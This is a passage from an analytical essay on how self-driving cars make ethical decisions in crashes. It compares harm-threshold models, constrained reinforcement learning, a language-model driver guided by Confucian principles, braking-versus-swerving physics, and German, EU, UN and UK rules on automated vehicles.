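At 54 km/h, all three crashes exceed the limits, so the altruistic car stops protecting the pedestrian and minimises harm to its own passengers. Evans and colleagues assume that each manoeuvre has an 80% chance of going as planned and a 10% chance of turning into each neighbouring one. The passengers' harm is 0 if the car hits the pedestrian, 8.77 if it hits the other car and 15.80 if it hits the wall, in units based on the change of speed. Aiming at the pedestrian has an expected harm of 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46, compared with 7.02 for the other car and 12.64 for the wall, so the car steers into the pedestrian.

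The egoistic car also acts against its main aim at this speed and hits the wall to spare the others. At 27 km/h, hitting either the wall or the pedestrian stays within the limits, so each car can follow its main aim.

These results follow from the definitions, but they show how abruptly a threshold can change a decision. If the altruistic car would hit the wall at just under 28 km/h, it chooses the wall to spare the pedestrian. At a slightly higher speed, it gives the pedestrian's life no weight. A small error in the estimated impact speed would be enough to change who the victim is. A weighted sum can also switch suddenly between two trajectories, but it does so when their totals are nearly equal, so the two choices are about equally good by its own standard.

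Evans and colleagues note that the German ethics commission forbids any distinction by age, which would rule out their sample ranking and leave only broad types such as cyclist and pedestrian. Many people would then have the same rank, and the harm calculation would decide between them. The theory also leaves others to choose the ranking and the profile, so somebody still has to make the decisions that nobody has agreed on, now as ranks and limits.

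### Harm as a cost during training

The designs described so far apply people's values while the car is driving. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) applies them during training, so that the network learns to avoid risky behaviour. The network chooses a speed, a sideways position and how far ahead to plan, up to two seconds. Conventional software then turns these choices into a smooth path and follows it.

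Training uses two separate scores. The reward is for driving well. The car earns points for keeping up its speed, making progress and arriving, and loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The cost is for putting people at risk, and it combines the Munich planner's terms for average risk, inequality and worst harm. Training then looks for the policy *π* that solves

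maximise *J*(*π*) subject to *D*(*π*) ≤ *η*

where *J* is the expected total reward, *D* the expected total cost and *η* a limit that the designers set.

To do this, the method subtracts *λ*(*D* − *η*) from the reward and adjusts the multiplier *λ* during training. While the cost *D* is over the limit *η*, *λ* rises, which penalizes risk more heavily, and once the cost is under the limit, *λ* falls. Training thus finds a rate for trading progress against risk that meets the limit, so the designers don't have to set that rate in advance. They must still choose the limit and the weights inside the cost. The Ethical Decision Head instead adds its safety constraints and human preferences together at a fixed rate.

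In ordinary traffic the cost is almost always close to 0, so the network has little to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore replay surprising moments more often during training, including the rare dangerous ones. They trained the network on 1,300 recorded scenarios from Waymo's data and tested it on 75 others. The table shows the average risk in the tests. Where risk was limited, the limit was 0.6.

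| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Cost subtracted from the reward, no limit | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit on cost, without the extra replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Limit on cost, with the extra replay | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The full system reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with training on the reward alone. Without the extra replay, the limit worked no better than subtracting the cost. In the training runs that Li and Okhrin show, only the full system met the limit.

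They also trained a selfish version that counted only the risk to the car. With the strictest limit, this version put both other people (0.099) and the car (0.041) at greater risk. Li and Okhrin conclude that considering other people makes the car itself safer, but this holds for only two of the three limits they tested. With the loosest limit, the selfish car had the lower risk to itself, at 0.025 compared with 0.031.

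One test scenario resembles the cyclist case, with heavy traffic in the opposite lane. The car trained on the reward alone tried to overtake and left the cyclist very little room. The full system stayed behind because overtaking was risky. Neither its reward nor its cost includes lane markings, so on an empty road a solid line would give this car no reason to wait, and it might well make the overtake that a filter forbids.

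The limit also applies to the average over many drives, not to each decision. If nine drives in ten had no cost and the tenth had a cost of 6, the average would still be 0.6. A limit on each trajectory, like the Munich planner's, would rule out the worst moments of that tenth drive.

There is another gap in how the cost measures risk. In Li and Okhrin's formula, the probability of a collision is 0 unless the car's outline overlaps the other road user's predicted outline. A path that clears the cyclist's predicted position by the width of a hand therefore adds no collision risk to the cost, even though cyclists wobble. To use this cost to teach the car to leave enough room, a designer would have to change the formula.

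The training data also limit what the network can learn. Li and Okhrin assumed perfect perception, and for pedestrians and cyclists they calculated risk from the movements people actually made, with some random noise added. A car on the road can't know those movements in advance. Reed and colleagues also point out that crashes are so rare and varied that no set of training examples can cover them all. Replaying recorded dangerous moments more often during training therefore helps the network only in similar situations.

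### Explanations in words

Goodall's third phase was meant to let people correct what the network had learned. He suggested rule extraction, which translates a network's inner workings into rules and then into ordinary sentences. Goodall conceded that some decisions don't fit any rule and that some rules would be too complicated to be useful. This seriously limits the technique's use in investigating crashes. If the extracted rules matched the network's choice in 98% of situations, for example, the remaining 2% could include most of the crashes.

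Language models can produce explanations in a different way, by writing out their reasoning before they act. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, tested a language-model driver that follows written moral principles. They used a language model to pick out keywords from 131 Confucian classics, then condensed the keywords by hand into ten principles, including benevolence, moderation and propriety. They also prepared 135 example cases, each with a traffic scene, the relevant principles, some reasoning and an action.

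At each step, the software finds the three cases in which the vehicles' positions and movements are most similar to those in the current scene. The language model reads these cases and a description of the scene, writes out its reasoning and picks one of five actions, such as slowing down or changing lane. The principles are only advice to the model, so they constrain its choice much less than a filter would.

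The researchers tested the driver on a simulated motorway with three levels of traffic. The table shows how often each version completed 30 steps without a collision.

| Version | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Confucian principles | 93.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |
| Same scenes, no principles | 85.5% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| General safety rules instead | 88.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |
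| No principles, told to drive conservatively | 93.0% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| Best earlier language-model driver | 85.0% | 63.5% | 47.0% |

Adding the principles raised the success rate by 5 to 9 percentage points in the same scenes, but the car drove a little more slowly relative to the traffic. Even without the principles, the car kept most of its 25-point lead over the best earlier driver in heavy traffic, so that lead came mainly from other parts of the design.

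In heavy traffic, the driver with general safety rules scored 23 points lower than the one with no principles. Bi and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that Confucian principles add something that safety rules lack. The result is also a warning that written guidance can change a language model's driving in ways its writers would not expect. The simulation contained only motorway traffic, with no cyclists and no situations that called for breaking a rule, so it doesn't show how the model would handle the solid line.

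Bi and colleagues also used published evaluation software to rate how well the model's reasoning and choices reflected Confucian values in 40 decisions. The average rating was 4.4 out of 5. This measures whether an explanation sounds Confucian, not whether the reasons it gives caused the action.

In one example, the car has 43 metres clear ahead in its lane, while a vehicle in the lane to its left is only 4 metres ahead. The model decides to stay in its lane and cites the Confucian virtues of wisdom, propriety, moderation, empathy, righteousness and benevolence, but the distances alone are enough to explain the decision.

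Comparing the car's driving with and without the principles gives better evidence of cause. In light traffic, the car changed lanes in 4.9% of steps with the principles and 8.6% without them, so the principles affected how it drove on average. To test whether a principle caused a particular decision, the researchers could remove it from the retrieved cases, keep everything else the same and see whether the model still chose the same action.

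Explanations that come from a formula have a similar weakness. Suryana and colleagues suggest working backwards from the trajectory a car took to the weights that would have produced it. But in the cyclist example, the car overtakes whether the policymaker has 10% of the weight or 90%, so seeing it overtake reveals very little about how much weight its designers gave the law. An investigator would learn more by varying the scene, such as by adding oncoming traffic or moving the cyclist closer to the line, until the car no longer overtook.

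## Why every design is incomplete and what the car does then

The designers of all three kinds of system acknowledge that their designs are incomplete. Geisslinger presents the Munich harm calculation as a first suggestion, Mbrice and colleagues say that their learned system reflects the judgments of only two raters, and Gros and colleagues admit that writing down all the knowledge their hybrid needs is slow and prone to error. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), a study by legal scholars and vehicle engineers in Hungary, calls building a "fully ethical" machine an unsolved problem.

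### Gaps that engineering can narrow

Some situations match no rule and no training example. For example, road workers may paint a temporary line across a permanent one, and a car with a rule for each line may have no rule for where they cross. A harm calculation always produces an answer, but in a strange enough situation the answer is based on injury data from very different crashes.

More recordings and better simulators make such surprises rarer, but they can't show that none are left. A standard statistical estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the chance that the next event will be of a new kind at roughly the share of past events that were the only one of their kind. If a company has logged 10,000 unusual events and 200 of them were one-offs, the next unusual event has about a 1 in 50 chance of being a new kind.

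Companies reduce the problem by limiting where and when the car drives. Engineers call the conditions a car is built for its operational design domain, or ODD. Under EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer sets the boundaries of the domain, and the car has to detect when something like fog, darkness or missing lane markings takes it outside them. Hölzer warns against the "ODD fallacy", the assumption that a car that can drive itself in one domain will do equally well in another.

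Engineers can also give the car more information. Paulo and Kirchmair expect connected cars to share what they detect, so that each one knows the traffic along its whole route. Hölzer thinks this greatly overestimates the technology. Even a perfect network of cars would miss a pedestrian none of them could see, and no sensor can detect a decision the pedestrian hasn't made yet.

### Gaps that engineering cannot close

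Designers have left many numbers for someone else to set, such as the weights in the Munich planner and the values in the goal function that Reed and colleagues proposed. Engineers can work out the effects of each setting. They might tell a transport minister that a stricter limit on risk would prevent ten injuries a year in a city and add a minute to the average trip. The minister would still have to decide whether preventing those injuries justifies the longer trips.

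People also disagree about the principles behind the numbers. *According to Whose Morals?* goes too far when it argues that moral judgment is too vague and context-dependent for anyone to translate moral preferences into a formal specification. Noothigattu and colleagues turned the answers of 1.3 million people into a list of weights that a car could follow, though they could not produce a list that all those people would accept.

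Better engineering can make the disagreement matter less often. At 50 km/h, a car covers 14 metres in a second and needs 12 metres to stop, so a car that notices a danger one second earlier may avoid having to hit anyone.

Researchers also have no agreed test of success. The Munich team added up the harm in simulated crashes, Mbrice and colleagues counted how often their system matched a codebook, and Bi and colleagues counted drives without a collision, so nobody can rank the three systems on these results. Longer tests would make each measurement more precise but wouldn't settle which one to use. In *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans*, Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair (2025) identify what is missing as "a precise definition of what constitutes ethically acceptable behavior" (quoted in Hölzer).

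### Stopping when there is time

Since some gaps will remain, a car needs a fallback for when its rules conflict, do not apply or give no clear answer. If there is time, it can pull over, which the EU rules call a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car slows to a stop in the safest possible place and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, half as hard as in an emergency stop. It may drive on only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone.

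Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving similarly requires that the car be able to reach a "risk-minimized state", in which it stands still with its hazard lights on, as Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) explain in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*. The law also requires a human supervisor, who can switch the car off remotely or approve a manoeuvre. For example, the supervisor could allow a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry to cross a solid line to get past.

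Neither the gentle stop nor the supervisor is much use in an emergency. From 50 km/h, the gentle stop takes 24 metres and three and a half seconds. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car reaches them in about a second, before a supervisor could make sense of the picture on the screen.

### Swerving under three conditions

Goodall's fallback for an emergency was to "brake and evade". He did not specify which way the car should steer or what it should do if every way out endangers someone.

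UN Regulation 157 is more specific. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which do the driving in some conditions but need a person who is ready to take over. According to Hölzer, it lets the car swerve to avoid an imminent crash only under three conditions:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the people in the car and other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or person in the car's predicted path.
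- It does not force a vehicle in the lane the car enters to slow down unmanageably.

The second condition resolves the trolley problem for cars of this type. A car may not swerve into one person to spare five, because that would cause a collision with that person. The condition applies however many people are at risk, so it rules options out rather than being weighed against other factors.

The first condition still requires the car to compare the harm from two trajectories, which is hard to estimate. It can also be read in two ways. In Goodall's bridge example, driving off the bridge hurts only the car's occupant. If swerving must be at least as safe for each person, the car must not swerve, because the occupant would be worse off than in the head-on crash with the bus. If only the total harm matters, the car may drive off the bridge when the bus carries enough people.

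### What German law settles

The German law applies to cars that need no driver within a specified area. It requires them to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, such as someone's life or property, it must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If every option puts human life at risk, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

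A car in Germany therefore isn't allowed to adopt the Moral Machine visitors' preference for sparing the young. But none of the three requirements mentions how many people are at risk. If a car must hit either one adult or three, and its software has no information about who they are, the number of people is not a personal characteristic, and the law doesn't settle whether the car may take it into account.

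Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that the law falls short as a model for other countries because it avoids regulating such dilemmas comprehensively. He thinks that states have a duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and that this duty supports a principle of minimising harm, possibly even by offsetting some lives against others. The German ethics commission, whose report the law builds on, rejected such offsetting. Kriebitz and colleagues also find that the law handles unavoidable accidents poorly.

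The EU rules repeat the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics and add that the car may not prioritise its occupants' lives over those of people outside it. This rules out a planner that minimises only the car's risk. Unlike Regulation 157, the EU's performance requirements list braking and evasive steering as emergency responses without giving priority to either.

### Can software follow these rules?

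Sütfeld and colleagues applied the German and EU rules to three traffic scenarios in which ethical, legal and practical claims conflict, and concluded that the rules "fail to guide or limit automated vehicle behavior in any meaningful way". The rules were written for people, who can interpret abstract language, but a planner needs numbers and logical conditions. A car's perception of the world is also always incomplete and uncertain, which the rules don't account for.

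Two programmers can claim to follow the law's "highest priority" for human life and still make cars behave differently. Suppose a scooter has fallen over in the road and the car cannot stop in time. It can hit the scooter, or steer around it with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. One programmer reads "highest priority" as a strict ordering, so the car hits the scooter. The other gives a death a very large weight, such as the $9.1 million from the US guidance. The risk then counts for 91 cents, less than the damage from hitting the scooter, so the car steers around it.

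When the car is unsure what it sees, someone must also decide what probability of a person is enough for the priority for human life to apply. If the car calculates a 5% chance that a shape in the road is a child and a 95% chance that it is a bag, a threshold of 10% would make it ignore the shape. A threshold of 1% would make it brake, but it would also brake hard for a lot of litter.

The EU rules have a similar problem. Under them, the car should take the vulnerability of road users into account, but it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. An 80-year-old pedestrian is more vulnerable than a 20-year-old because of age, which is a personal characteristic. A manufacturer could reconcile the two rules by considering only whether someone is on foot, on a bicycle or in a vehicle, as the Munich planner does, but this is the manufacturer's interpretation.

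Sütfeld and colleagues object to this most of all, arguing that the public should not leave ethical decisions about its safety to private companies. Somebody has to translate the law into code, and if regulators don't, companies will.

Their conclusion is too strong for the ban on using personal characteristics. A regulator can check whether a planner uses age or sex as an input, and can run the same simulated crash with an older and a younger pedestrian to see if the car behaves differently. The ban therefore limits what a company may do, even though its exact scope is unclear. The criticism is much more convincing for the duty to reduce harm and the priority for life, which depend on numbers that the rules don't specify.

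### The case for braking

Hölzer proposes a simpler answer, which is that in a crash scenario the car should brake by default instead of swerving, at least until engineers can manage the uncertainty that swerving brings. He argues that both Regulation 157 and the German law already favor this approach. The claim that swerving reduces harm is justified only if the car can predict the result well enough, including how everyone nearby will react.

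Regulation 157 provides for a human driver in reserve, and the German law does not. Hölzer argues that this makes little difference in an emergency because asking someone to take over a moment before a crash serves no purpose, so the car has to make the decision in both cases.

He also argues from fairness. If a trolley-like dilemma did occur on the road, he expects that someone breaking the law would usually have caused it, so swerving could shift the danger from that person to someone obeying the law. Hölzer cites the Moral Machine, whose visitors favoured people crossing legally, although less strongly than he suggests. The argument also doesn't cover every case, since a burst tyre, a deer or a small child can create a dilemma without anyone being at fault.

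Braking also reduces the harm, which the "stay on course" option in surveys does not. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h has 10 metres left before it reaches a group of people. If it brakes hard, it hits them at about 21 km/h, which is below the speed at which Evans and colleagues count the risk to a pedestrian as severe. A trolley case has no such option, because everyone on the track dies unless the trolley turns.

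Hölzer discloses that he works for Mercedes-Benz and says the views in the article are his own. The disclosure matters because a braking default suits carmakers. It is easier to build than a system that swerves safely, and it spares the company from explaining why its car steered towards a particular person. Kirchmair notes that Mercedes also received one of the first approvals under Regulation 157. These interests don't make Hölzer's argument wrong, and much of the argument can be tested with simple physics.

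### When braking moves the danger

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, another car is following 10 metres behind at the same speed, and a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as possible, at 8 metres per second squared.

If the self-driving car also brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 12 metres, far short of the pedestrian, and the car behind hits it at a relative speed of about 43 km/h. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 24 metres, still short of the pedestrian, and the car behind stops with about a metre to spare. So the instruction to brake is incomplete. The car also has to decide how hard to brake, because braking harder than necessary can cause a crash.

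If the pedestrian is only 15 metres ahead, a car that brakes gently would hit them at about 31 km/h. Braking hard would stop it in time, but the car behind could run into it, putting the people in both cars at risk. If the cars weigh the same, that crash would change the speed of each by about 22 km/h, which is less dangerous for someone in a seat belt than being hit at 31 km/h is for a pedestrian. Hard braking is probably the right choice, although the impact could push the front car towards the pedestrian.

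The driver behind was also following too closely, so Hölzer's argument from fairness applies to that driver, but not to the passengers in either car, who had no control over the gap. If a motorcyclist is behind instead, hard braking protects one vulnerable road user by endangering another. A planner that accounts only for what is ahead would miss this, so a good braking default needs rear-facing sensors and some way to weigh what they detect.

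Braking can also be the wrong response. It doesn't help Goodall's car at the red light, which is already stopped when the truck approaches from behind. A car that brakes halfway across a junction may stop in the path of a vehicle it would otherwise have cleared.

### When swerving works better

A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, but the distance it travels forward while moving sideways grows only in proportion to its speed, because the sideways move takes the same time at any speed. Moving *w* metres sideways at a constant sideways acceleration *a* takes √(2*w*/*a*) seconds. The table uses a sideways move of 2 metres at 5 metres per second squared and, as before, braking at 8 metres per second squared.

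| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 metres sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 12 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 25 m |
| 130 km/h | 81 m | 32 m |

Swerving gains almost nothing in town, but on a fast road it can avoid a crash that braking cannot. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, the car hits it at about 61 km/h if it only brakes, but misses it if it swerves.

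Braking while steering is better still, but the two share the tyres' grip. If the tyres can provide a total of 8 metres per second squared in any direction, using 5 for steering leaves √(8² − 5²), or about 6.2, for braking. The car then clears the obstacle within about 22 metres and has slowed to 80 km/h by that point.

These figures make swerving look easier than it is, because they ignore the time the car needs to straighten up, the risk of skidding or rolling over, and whatever may be in the next lane. But they show that a ban on swerving would lead to more deaths on fast roads if the car could reliably tell that the next lane was empty. Hölzer's proposal could allow swerving in that case, since he calls braking a default and ties it to present uncertainty. Regulation 157 already allows it, because a swerve into a clear lane can meet all three of its conditions.

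Braking is therefore a good fallback at low speeds, where it is little worse than the alternatives and keeps the car predictable. At high speeds, designers have to decide how certain the car must be that a lane is clear before it may swerve. Suppose braking would cause a serious injury half the time, while swerving would cause one only if the lane is not clear. The car would then reduce expected serious injuries by swerving whenever it is more than 50% sure that the lane is clear. Few people would accept a threshold that low, because the person in the next lane had no part in the emergency. Requiring 99% certainty would protect that person much better but leave the car's occupants to bear more of the risk.

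### Measuring cars against a careful driver

Regulators are setting a standard for the car's driving as a whole. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for cars that do all the driving. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), reported that a car would have to drive at least as well as a competent human, and that the rules would probably take effect in about a month.

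As of early December 2026, the UN regulation is not yet in force. Under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object to what will become Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth object, it will count as adopted and take effect when that period ends, around the end of January 2027.

The regulation describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept, without attaching a crash rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept. They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or with a list of good driving behaviours, and the proposal favours neither method. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the company's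 safety management, its written case that the car is safe, and monitoring once the car is on the road.

This is a sensible way to regulate a fast-changing technology, but two companies could meet the same standard by different measures. The UN's working group will discuss how to assess a competent and careful driver in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, according to an agenda on GlobalAutoRegs. The agenda also includes end-to-end systems, the kind of single network that Tesla uses.

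Britain is taking a similar approach. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish the safety principles it will use to decide which cars may drive themselves. The government published a draft in June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) said the consultation would close on 9 September and expected the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

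The draft sets the standard as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The government asked for evidence on what the phrase means, but no clear definition emerged, and most respondents described behaviours such as anticipating hazards and avoiding harsh braking. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

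The British government considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. It expects early trials to be too small to give statistically meaningful results. Suppose a trial covers a million miles, and human drivers average 3.8 injury crashes over that distance, as Waymo's figures imply for its American cities. Cars only as safe as those drivers would have a 2% chance of finishing the trial without an injury crash and an 11% chance of having no more than one, so even a single injury crash would leave it unclear whether the cars were safer than human drivers.

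A large fleet could meet a numerical target more convincingly, but setting that target would require a crash rate for careful drivers. Waymo's cars have injury crashes at 18% of the rate in its benchmark for human drivers. They therefore crash less often than careful drivers too, unless careful drivers' rate is 18% of the benchmark or less. Checking this would require separating careful drivers from the rest in the crash records.

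The draft's ten principles include requirements that a car obey traffic law, behave predictably, minimise risk to its occupants and others, and avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. The last of these would give regulators a reason to reject a car that reduced crashes overall by moving danger from passengers to cyclists. But the draft doesn't rank the principles, so it doesn't specify what a car should do when obeying the law and minimising risk conflict, as they can when the car is behind a cyclist on a road with a solid line.

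Comparing the car with a human driver helps least in an unavoidable crash. Careful drivers differ from others mainly in how rarely they face one. With half a second left, even the best driver acts by reflex, so the car has no considered human choice to match. A company that wants approval will have to say what its car does in that half second, and the regulator will have to judge the answer on its merits.
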